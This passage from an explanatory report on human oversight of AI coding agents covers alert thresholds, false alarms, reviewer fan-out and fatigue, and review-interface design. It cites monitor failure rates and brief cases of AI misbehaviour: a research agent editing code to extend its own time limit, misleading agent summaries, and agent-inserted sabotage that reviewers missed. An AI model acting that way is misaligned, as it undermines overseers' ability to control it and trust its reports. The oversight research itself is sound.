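But false alarms also reduced reliance. Even before any alert, students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure had an average tracking error of 243, compared with about 100 for students with a perfect aid, although neither group had reason to watch the gauge while the aid was silent. (The report gives 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, but says the perfect aid was better, so the two figures are probably swapped.) The miss-prone group's error was 182, which did not differ significantly from 243.

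Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses, and may then distrust the whole system. The students may also have checked the gauge beforehand to judge the next alert. This would have made some sense, because an alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and was false in almost half of them. Either way, a reviewer who gets many false alarms might keep watching the log even when there are no alerts, which defeats the purpose of having alerts.

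Moderate numbers of false alarms may be less harmful. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes two experiments, each with 12 student pilots who did a tracking task while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. In one version of the first experiment, the aid made ten misses and ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the second, it made four misses and 16 false alarms. The second group tracked better, with an average error of 245 versus 274, and was much better at telling dangerous aircraft from safe ones (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89).

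Wickens and Colcombe can't fully explain the size of that improvement. Different people took part in the two experiments, and the second aid was slightly more accurate. But about 72% of its alerts were true, compared with 56% for the aid with many false alarms in the students' gauge task. People may tolerate false alarms as long as most alerts are real. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to settings where dangerous events are so rare that most alerts are false.

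### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Harmful actions by an agent are probably much rarer than failures in these experiments. The share of alerts that are real depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful:

share of alerts that are real = (catch rate × base rate) ÷ [catch rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the results depend on the false-alarm rate as follows:

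| False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 50 | 64% |

Most alerts are false because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to 99,900 harmless actions, while the 90% catch rate applies to only 100 harmful ones. Catching every harmful action would raise the share of real alerts only from 1.8% to 2.0% if the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%. For half of the alerts to be real at a 90% catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

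The same monitor is much more reliable when it doesn't flag an action than when it does. With 5% false alarms, it leaves about 94,900 actions unflagged, and ten of these are harmful, or about one in 9,500. An overseer therefore has good reason to trust the absence of an alert, at least for the kinds of harm the monitor can detect, but has to check about 56 alerts to find one real problem. An overseer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time but would miss all 90 harmful actions the monitor had caught.

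Some monitors raise few enough alerts for people to check them all. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that over about five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. It raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, which went to people for review. Many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. The number of alerts doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

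### Choosing the threshold

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the monitor raises an alert, but the monitor will then miss more harmful actions. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code shows how steep this trade-off can be. A fast filter examines each action and errs on the side of blocking. A slower stage, which reasons before it decides, then re-examines only the actions the filter flagged. Anthropic reports that the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, the figures mentioned earlier.

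If one action in 1,000 were harmful, these rates would give the following results for 100,000 actions:

| | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged, out of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions flagged, out of 99,900 | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.1% | 17% |

Using the filter alone would catch about ten more harmful actions but add about 8,100 false alarms, or nearly 780 for each extra catch. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each false alarm would need about six and a half hours per extra catch. This estimate is rough because the two settings differed on only about five of Anthropic's 52 dangerous test actions.

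Claude Code avoids most interruptions from false alarms by reporting the blocked action to the agent, which then looks for another way to do the task. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually just makes the agent try again.

The calculation also assumes that people check the last alert as carefully as the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the monitor sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the most suspicious 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the monitor let some of them pass without review.

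Turan points out that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that no people took part in the simulation. Two thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous or needed approval, far more than in ordinary work. Still, the simulation shows how extra alerts could make oversight worse. Whether they do depends on how quickly real reviewers tire, and measuring that would require an experiment with people.

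Changing the threshold won't help much if the monitor can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* summarises an outside test of Anthropic's check. The tasks included deleting old branches and restarting services, and some instructions were more specific than others. The check blocked 27 of 142 harmful actions (19%) and 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%), so at that setting a block was no evidence of harm. A language model did much of the labelling, with some human verification, so some labels may be wrong. But the result suggests that a monitor's performance on ordinary work may not carry over to unclear requests.

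### Alerts that show how likely a problem is

A monitor could show how likely a problem is, rather than alerting at a single threshold. For example, it could use amber alerts for possible problems and red alerts for probable ones. Overseers could then interrupt their work for red alerts and leave amber ones until later.

The evidence for these likelihood alerts is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe cite an experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which such alerts improved performance on the alerted task when a simultaneous tracking task was hard, but did not improve the tracking. They also cite a study by St. John and Manes in which likelihood information made people more accurate at a search task, but they had no second task.

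In their own experiments, Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from likelihood alerts. In the first, pilots using these alerts responded faster when tracking was easy but more slowly when it was hard. Their tracking error was also about 7% higher than with simple on-off alerts. In the second, likelihood alerts made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when tracking was hard.

However, the levels in these experiments added little information, which may explain the poor results. In the first experiment, 81% of the highest-level alerts were true, barely more than the 78% for the on-off alert. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. In both experiments, about half of the "maybe" alerts were true, so pilots still had to check them. A fairer test would use a top level that was much more reliable than the on-off alert.

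Anthropic's two stages could provide such a level. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, 17% of the actions that both stages flag would be harmful, so these could get a red alert. Actions that the filter flags but the second stage clears could get an amber alert, but only about 0.13% of those would be harmful, hardly more than the 0.1% for all actions. The amber alerts would add about 8,100 items to the overseer's list, and the overseer would have almost no reason to look at any particular one. A level's usefulness depends on how much it changes the chance of harm, so a designer should calculate this before adding a colour.

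Ranking alerts is another way to help people decide which to check first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a method that ranks an agent monitor's alerts for human review without suppressing any. The monitor's original decisions stay in force, and a high rank does not guarantee that an alert is safe to dismiss. Ranking can save time if reviewers have more alerts than they can check, but it can't help them find harmful actions that the monitor never flagged.

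### Sounds that interrupt visual work

Designers often use sound for alerts because people can notice it wherever they are looking. Multiple resource theory predicts that when the ongoing work is visual, using sound helps people both respond to the alert and keep doing the work well. Auditory preemption theory predicts that a sound immediately pulls attention away from the visual work, so people respond better to the alert but do worse at the work.

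Both theories predict that sound helps with the interrupting task, and experiments support this. In Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt's *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources*, participants steered a simulated vehicle while entering phone numbers, and did better at entering the numbers when they heard them than when they read them.

Wickens and Colcombe's experiments also tested how alerts affected the ongoing task. In the first experiment, pilots detected conflicts much more accurately with spoken alerts than with a coloured border (d′ of 2.14 compared with 1.37), and their tracking was equally good with both. This fits multiple resource theory. In the second, where alerts were more frequent, tracking error was about 5% higher with spoken alerts, which fits auditory preemption.

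The 5% difference was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that sound itself disrupts visual work. A sudden noise can also startle people, and a spoken message takes effort to understand. The visual alert in these experiments lit up the whole border of the traffic display, so pilots could see it without looking away from the tracking task. A small icon in the corner of a reviewer's screen would be easier to miss.

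A sound seems most useful for alerting code reviewers to urgent problems they would otherwise notice too late. Using it for every amber alert would interrupt them often, and usually unnecessarily.

### Waiting for a natural break

Even when an alert is real, switching tasks to handle it is disruptive. *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) reports an experiment on how much this disruption depends on timing. Fifty people did short computer tasks, such as adding numbers, answering questions about a text and filling in forms. They also had to read news summaries or make decisions about shares. These extra tasks appeared in the middle of the main tasks for half of the participants, and between main tasks for the other half.

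People interrupted in the middle of a task took 3% to 27% longer on the main tasks and made twice as many errors as those interrupted between tasks. They were also 31% to 106% more annoyed, and their anxiety rose twice as much. Both groups did the same amount of work, so extra work can't explain the difference. Bailey and Konstan attribute the difference to the drop in mental workload between tasks. Their main tasks took only about 30 seconds each, so delaying an interruption by a few seconds was often enough to reach a break.

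Programmers also seem to prefer suggestions at natural breaks. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant made 229 unrequested suggestions about code quality. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared after they had committed their code (saved a finished set of changes). They dismissed 62% of those that appeared mid-task, for example just after they had rejected an edit by the AI.

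Timing may not be the only reason, because the suggestions also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the changes, but after a user rejected one of its edits, it offered more help. These were also suggestions, not safety alerts, so a high engagement rate doesn't show that people would catch more errors.

*Assistance or Disruption* (2025) reports similar results for 398 occasions when an AI assistant took the initiative during programming. People engaged with the assistant in 212 cases, were disrupted in 48, and ignored or didn't notice it in the other 138. Intervening at the end of a subtask generally worked best, but intervening after every completed block of code produced too many messages, and people ignored about half of them. Waiting for a natural break therefore helps only if the system doesn't treat every small pause as one.

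How long an alert can wait depends on what happens in the meantime. An alert about the missing permission check on the invoice page can wait until the reviewer finishes the current file, because the code is not yet in use. An alert that the agent is about to delete customers' invoices needs immediate attention unless the agent stops before the deletion and waits for a decision. If it does stop, the reviewer can finish the file first, and the delay only holds up the agent.

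## Supervising several agents at once

Three of a developer's five agents may have stopped by the time the developer finishes reviewing one change. A person's fan-out is the number of agents they can keep working without loss of performance. Researchers developed this measure for people who control several robots.

### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore the robot's performance. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, relates the number of robots a person can operate to interaction time and a similar measure, activity time. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues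 (2005) use neglect tolerance to work out how a person could spend the time that a robot's autonomy frees up.

While one robot works alone, its operator can attend to others. Each of the others takes up one interaction time, so the operator can fit in neglect time ÷ interaction time of them. Adding the original robot gives:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

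Suppose a coding agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of review. The fan-out is (20 + 5) ÷ 5 = 5. If the reviewer also spends 2 minutes reading the agent's log and test results, the interaction time rises to 7 minutes and the fan-out falls to 27 ÷ 7, or about 3.9.

The diagnostics could still make up for the time they add. The reviewer could keep supervising five agents if the log cut the time needed for the code from 5 minutes to 3, or if it helped them give better instructions, so that each agent could safely run for 28 minutes instead of 20 (28 ÷ 7 + 1 = 5).

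Reviewers can also raise their fan-out by skimming. One minute per review would give a fan-out of 21, but a review that leaves other people's invoices open to anyone has not brought the work up to an acceptable level. Reviewers rarely know what they have missed, so the measured interaction time may only reflect when they stopped reading. A fan-out for code review is therefore of little use without the catch rate, the share of defects that reviewers find.

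Neglect time is just as hard to measure, because the length of a run doesn't show when the agent went wrong. An agent that misreads its task in the third minute of a 20-minute run may carry on for another 17. Runs of 20 minutes are also much longer than usual in Claude Code, where the median is 45 seconds and Anthropic found that nearly every percentile of run length below the 99th stayed relatively stable. An overseer who needs a minute to respond after a median run has a fan-out of only 1.75.

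### Agents that wait

The basic formula assumes that the overseer responds as soon as an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add two kinds of waiting for people who supervise drones. A drone may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention:

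fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each coding agent in the example waits one minute in the queue and another four before the reviewer notices it, the fan-out falls from 5 to 20 ÷ (5 + 5) + 1 = 3. The formula counts waiting as time the reviewer spends on the agent. This isn't literally true, but the reviewer isn't keeping an agent at work while it waits.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulation in which 12 people each supervised four drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew planned routes, and the operators had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. After selecting a drone, operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to solve its problem. Waits in the queue averaged 35.0 seconds, but waits the researchers attributed to the operator not noticing a problem averaged 263.7 seconds. Waits of the second kind made up 63% of all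 waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

When an operator was doing nothing, the researchers inferred that the operator had not noticed the problem. Some of these operators may have seen it and still been thinking about it, so the average may overstate how long problems went unnoticed.

Developers describe the same kind of delay. In interviews for *ParallelPilot*, 14 developers who had run several coding agents at once described what usually made them step in. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, although both needed an immediate response. Some returned to a session to find it had been stuck on an unanswered question.

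Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity in the drone experiment by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four decision aids the operators had. The drop was smallest with an aid that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators with this aid still overlooked other problems.

One aid highlighted periods in which several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes to avoid them. Operators became fixated on these predicted problems. In the harder session, they left drones waiting unnoticed for significantly longer than operators with the most automated aid did, apparently because the display drew their attention away from current work. However, only three people used each aid, and some of the recommended changes created new conflicts, so bad advice may have caused part of the longer waits.

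### Why fan-out is an upper bound

Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected formula as only an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, partly because it treats the vehicles as identical and independent of each other. Coding agents may not be independent, since they may edit the same file. One developer in the *ParallelPilot* interviews found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

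Supervising a mixture of agents also seems harder. *The impacts of multi-agent quantity, type and transparency on mental workload* describes simulations with an assistant that assigned uncrewed vehicles and a system that held ships in position. Workload rose and situation awareness fell as the number of agents increased, and awareness was lower when the agents were of different kinds.

The formula also leaves the reviewer no spare time. Five agents that each need 5 minutes in every 25 occupy the reviewer completely. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If the same limit applied to code review, the reviewer could supervise 3.5 agents instead of 5. The formula has no separate term for the time lost in switching between agents, and Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long operators took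 to get back into a problem.

Run times also vary, so several agents sometimes finish together. The table below shows the effect when runs last 20 minutes on average. It uses a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed run and review times, and assumes that the reviewer notices each finished agent immediately.

| Agents | Reviewer busy (5-minute reviews) | Average wait for review | Reviewer busy (7-minute reviews) | Average wait for review |
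|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 min | 67% | 4.3 min |
| 4 | 69% | 4.0 min | 81% | 7.6 min |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 min | 90% | 11.8 min |

With five agents, the extra 2 minutes of reading diagnostics nearly double the average wait, because each longer review also delays every agent behind it in the queue. To stay below the 70% limit, the reviewer could run four agents without the diagnostics but only three with them. These figures are long-run averages, and a reviewer can still be overloaded for ten minutes on a quiet day. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) adapted fan-out into a model that predicts failures of supervision in real time.

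### Six agent hours for every employee hour

Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), has the most detailed figures on how this works in an office. It reports that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. This count leaves out agents that run fully autonomously, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese article about the study. Another Chinese article, 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), points out that three agents that each run for an hour count as three hours. The ratio therefore doesn't mean six times the output.

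Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the hours for several departments, which assume a reading speed of 250 words per minute:

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
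|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the output. Much of it may not need reading, since an agent's output can include intermediate steps and abandoned attempts. But the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words per minute, which is for ordinary prose, and deciding whether code needs a permission check takes longer than reading it. Engineers therefore can't read everything, although these figures don't establish how much they should read.

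The study also found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*). If 80% of each cycle were interaction and waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's sense, the fan-out would be only 20 ÷ 80 + 1 = 1.25, which is hard to reconcile with six agent hours per employee hour. The mismatch probably arises because elapsed time includes meetings, lunch and nights, when nobody was there to answer. The 80% is therefore a poor measure of how overloaded people were while working.

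Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It often doesn't matter for oversight, because a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question usually finishes later, whereas a drone that waits may be flying into danger. An agent that has gone wrong and is still running is the greater concern, and the study's measure of waiting time doesn't include it.

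Agents also make it hard for people to choose which request to answer first. One engineer complained that they present trivial requests as urgently as serious ones. An overseer who can't tell these apart has to open every request to find out whether it matters, which adds to the interaction time for all the agents.

Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as building tools to show what agents are doing and monitoring the results. One engineer set up an agent to sort the requests from other agents. Meta-work's share of interactive sessions with Claude rose from 10% to 22%, and it was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. These figures count sessions, not working hours, so they don't show how much of the day employees spend managing agents. Some of the additional meta-work may also reduce the attention agents need later, if it produces good monitoring tools.

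These findings come from a single company, which sells the agents being studied. Its employees are unusually practiced with them, and one described an "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. The study draws on usage records, output measures, surveys and 17 interviews, and it found large increases in output, including a fivefold rise in engineers' code commits in six months. Review may have kept up with the extra commits, or people may have reviewed each change less thoroughly, and only a catch rate (the share of errors that reviewers catch) could show which happened.

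### Fatigue from overseeing AI

Supervising agents may also tire people out. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for the consulting firm BCG. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue. The workers most at risk used several AI tools or oversaw several agents.

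According to Big Medium, which summarized the article for designers, a high degree of oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than a low degree. Self-rated productivity rose considerably when people went from one AI tool to two, rose less with a third, and fell beyond three. But people who used AI to take over routine tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than those who didn't, so the effect seems to depend on what the AI does for them.

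Correlations in a survey can't establish Big Medium's claim that oversight "caused" the extra effort. Demanding jobs may both require more oversight and tire people more, with or without AI. Axios quotes one of the researchers as saying that the problem affected people seen as high performers, and such people may take on more work. The cause could also run the other way, since someone already exhausted may rate the same amount of checking as more intensive.

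The fall in productivity beyond three tools has similar problems, so it is not evidence for a limit of three agents per person. Unless the survey followed the same people as they added tools, those with four tools may have had more complicated work than those with fewer. The number of tools also doesn't show how many agents someone supervises at once, because one tool can run a dozen agents and a person can use several tools one after another.

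The survey provides even less evidence about missed errors. Bedard and colleagues link the fatigue to more errors by employees, but people can't report errors they never noticed. People may also feel more loaded without performing worse, as the experiments by Yeh and Wickens showed. Testing whether fatigue lowers the share of errors people catch would require randomly assigning them to supervise different numbers of agents and planting errors in the work.

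### A controlled test with parallel coding agents

The *ParallelPilot* study ran a controlled comparison of tools for supervising several coding agents, but did not vary the number of agents. Sixteen developers each worked on two small software projects, one with their usual kind of coding assistant and one with added support. Each project had six tasks and a 20-minute limit. The added support consisted of a planner that identified which tasks could run in parallel, a logger that summarised each session, and a dashboard that showed which agents were running, finished or waiting for an answer. The researchers varied the order of the two conditions and which project was paired with each condition.

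| | Usual tools | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of tracking the agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

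The differences in the first five rows were statistically significant, but those in the last two were not. Developers ran about one more agent at a time and completed tasks 63% faster, but they did not clearly feel more in control or better able to correct the agents.

The ratings suggest that the dashboard reduced the time agents spent waiting unnoticed, which was the largest source of delay in the drone experiment. As a diagnostic display, it seems to save more attention than it uses, at least for finding out which agent to attend to. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the dashboard, because participants got the planner and the logger at the same time. Planning probably helped too, since six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned about dividing up tasks when they later worked without it.

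Participants did not have to review the code in either condition. The researchers checked only that the changes matched the tasks participants reported as complete, so an error like the missing permission check could have counted as a success. This matters because, in a study that *ParallelPilot* cites, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. One participant who preferred the usual tools admitted to "not thinking as hard" with ParallelPilot.

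The experiment therefore shows that better displays can increase the number of agents people keep running, but not that people can oversee the larger number equally well. Reviewing the code would have increased the interaction time for every agent and might have removed some of the extra capacity. Most participants were also new to running agents in parallel, and their tasks were short. The more experienced developers in the earlier interviews most often ran three sessions at once, but the interviews did not measure how many errors they caught with three sessions compared with one.

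## Design rules for a review interface

Better displays can help developers keep more agents running, but a review interface also has to help them find errors. The research on attention, alerts and complacency suggests eight design rules. Most of the evidence comes from cockpits and laboratory tasks, and none of the experiments tested the rules together.

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Closest test with people overseeing AI |
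|---|---|---|
| Attach each diagnostic to the output it concerns | Reviewers look away from the work to read about the agent | Links from an answer to the agent's steps did not raise the catch rate in a study of 12 people |
| Show detail on demand | Long logs use up time and memory | The same study, which did not isolate this feature |
| Say what each passing check did not test | People stop looking after a pass | None known |
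| Ask for judgement on plans and irreversible steps | People approve frequent prompts out of habit | An experiment on plans for AI-written texts, with unclear results |
| Let automated checks screen first | Too many requests reach the overseer | An automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did |
| Keep sound for events that can't wait | Overseers miss urgent alerts, and minor ones interrupt them | None known |
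| Give diagnostics and outputs to different people when the stakes justify it | One person can't read both at once | None known |
| Keep seeding errors | Nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss | Experiments have used seeded errors to measure review, but not to maintain it |

### Diagnostics beside the code they concern

People who have to combine several pieces of information usually do better when the pieces are close together or look alike. *The Proximity Compatibility Principle* (Wickens and Carswell, 1995) applies this idea to aviation, graphs and decision aids. Conversely, when a task requires attention to only one item, other information nearby interferes.

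In *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display*, Andre and Wickens (1989) tested both halves of the proximity compatibility principle in three experiments. People watched a set of flight readings and either combined several to predict how likely the aircraft was to stall, or recalled a single one. As the principle predicts, similar colours suited the combined judgement and different colours suited recall of a single reading. The distance between readings did not have the predicted effect. In both tasks, performance depended most on how close the relevant readings were to irrelevant ones.

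Code review involves both kinds of task. A reviewer checking whether a test covers a branch has to combine the code with the test result, so a mark beside the line should help. The same mark may distract them when they have to concentrate on the code to work out what the branch does. The interface should therefore keep unrelated information away from the line and let the reviewer hide the marks.

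Research on head-up displays, which project instrument readings onto the pilot's view of the outside world, shows a risk of putting diagnostics on top of the work. *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays* (Fadden, Wickens and Ververs, 2000) pooled studies that compared these displays with the same information shown lower in the cockpit. The head-up position was better for most tasks, but on the final approach to landing, pilots who used it were worse at detecting entirely unexpected events. Images that lined up with the scene outside worked better than those that did not, which favours a mark on the suspect line over a floating window.

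*Head Up Versus Head Down* (2003) describes a similar trade-off for people who searched for hidden targets with either a head-mounted or a handheld display. When the head-mounted display showed little besides cues, it helped people find the cued targets but not others. When it also showed irrelevant information, people did worse than with the handheld display, and the difference grew with the amount of data they had to inspect.

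A reviewer who isn't thinking about permissions is much like a pilot who doesn't expect another aircraft on the runway. Marks on the code could help the reviewer find the faults they point to, but could also make the reviewer miss the rest. Designers should therefore mark few lines, and each mark should give the reviewer a reason to treat that line differently, such as "no test runs this line" or "the agent changed this after the tests passed". Meta's review screen already limits its highlighting to the riskiest 5% of changes.

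### Detail on demand

Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps and reasons behind it. A reviewer of the invoice page could select the branch for old e-mail links and see the few commands that produced it, instead of searching the whole log. The reviewer would then have to divide verbal processing between the log and the code only when they had a question about the code.

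How much to show depends on the reader. Passi and Singh suggest that an expert on a high-stakes task probably needs the detailed record, while a novice may need alerts and simpler summaries. Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, proposes dividing the record into four levels. For the invoice page, they might look like this:

- **Purpose:** let customers download past invoices.
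- **Logic:** keep the links in old e-mails working.
- **Tools:** edit the fourth file and run the tests.
- **Execution:** the exact commands and changes.

The reviewer would start at the top and go down only where something looked wrong. Simões-Marques reports no experiment on this layout. It borrows from a method that engineers developed for nuclear plants and other high-risk settings.

Hiding the log may conceal the only sign of trouble. In the fruit-fly analysis, the answer was within tolerance, and the agent's shortcut was visible only in the record of the run. An interface can reduce this risk by hiding routine steps but always showing exceptions, such as tests the agent deleted, files it touched outside the task, and departures from the approved plan. Software should take these from the raw record rather than the agent's summary, because agents' summaries can be misleading. Mitchell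 and colleagues recommend regularly comparing such summaries with the logs.

However, a fixed list of exceptions would not have exposed the fruit-fly shortcut, because calculating an average is an ordinary step. When the method matters as much as the result, someone still has to read how the agent reached that result.

### What a passing check leaves out

Passi and Singh describe another task from the same laboratory that shows how a good check can reassure people about the wrong thing. An agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, the data were wrong.

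The plot is quick to read, but it misses some faults. Python numbers frames from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The legs still alternate, so the plot still looks right. Designers could add a note beside the plot explaining that it doesn't test whether the labels match the frames.

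For the invoice page, the interface could replace "All tests passed" with "All tests passed on the current version. No test runs the branch for old e-mail links. No test tries to open another customer's invoice." A coverage tool, which records the lines that tests run, can supply the second sentence. The third is harder to supply because somebody has to think of the requirement first, and an agent that never considered permissions won't list them as untested. A safer source is a list that the team keeps for each type of change, with permissions included for any page that shows customer data.

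The evidence for this rule is indirect. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues knew that the required checks covered only basic functionality, yet they missed most of the silent defects, so a general warning is not enough. A specific warning might work better, since many of those programmers never tested a risk particular to the task. Dissanayake and colleagues did not try one.

A list of gaps could also mislead reviewers, who might assume that anything not on it has passed a test. Green check marks may have had a similar effect in the requirements-and-assumptions interface, making people more confident in wrong answers. An experimenter could check for this by planting some errors that the list points to and others that it omits. The list would be doing harm as well as good if reviewers who had it caught fewer of the omitted errors than reviewers who didn't.

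### Questions about plans and irreversible steps

Users of Claude Code approve nearly every individual action but reject plans much more often, and in Anthropic's experiment few testers refused a dangerous command. An interface should therefore prompt the reviewer only for decisions where a person can add something, such as whether the plan matches what they wanted or whether to take an irreversible step like deleting invoices. Editing a file on a separate copy of the code needs no approval, because the reviewer will see the edit later.

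Mitchell and colleagues call the limits on what an agent may do without approval "bounded autonomy". These limits must be kept where the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from the company Sakana AI that, when its experiments ran past a time limit, tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as one set of changes.

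Asking people fewer questions doesn't guarantee that they will think about each one. A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people reason before they can accept a system's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

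The analysis covered 199 people:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, and the three designs did not differ significantly. But people using them still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a designer who measured only that would have concluded that the forcing functions had no effect.

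In this study, participants found the task about equally difficult with and without the forcing functions (2.84 and 2.86 out of 5), though they rated the system as more complex with them. They also liked it slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so raising user satisfaction is a poor reason to remove a forcing function.

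Before seeing the agent's plan and test results, a reviewer could write down what the change must not allow, even though they can't write six files of code themselves first. This is a small version of what Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment, and it would give the reviewer a question of their own to answer as they read the code.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on AI plans. 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

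People who identified assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest faulty plans. They did significantly better than the "what if" group on both measures, but not significantly better than the control group. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most.

Their second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result, with the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group only 0.45 times those in the control group. This may be a labelling mistake, because the same analysis also implies that people were more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones, while the unadjusted results show the reverse. If the model actually predicted inaccurate feedback, the two analyses agree on both points and the questions about assumptions did help. Confirming this would require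 checking the data.

The four groups reported similar workloads. In separate interviews with 12 people, one called the "what if" questions "more mental work than I expected". Both types of question also prompted people to return to source material they had skipped, as a review interface should.

However, the experiment can't show whether questions about a plan distract people from the output, because every draft followed its plan. On the invoice page, the plan is sensible and the fault is only in the code. A reviewer who spent five minutes questioning the plan might have less time to find the fault. Questions about a plan should therefore come before the agent starts work, when there is no code to review yet.

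### Screening and rationing requests

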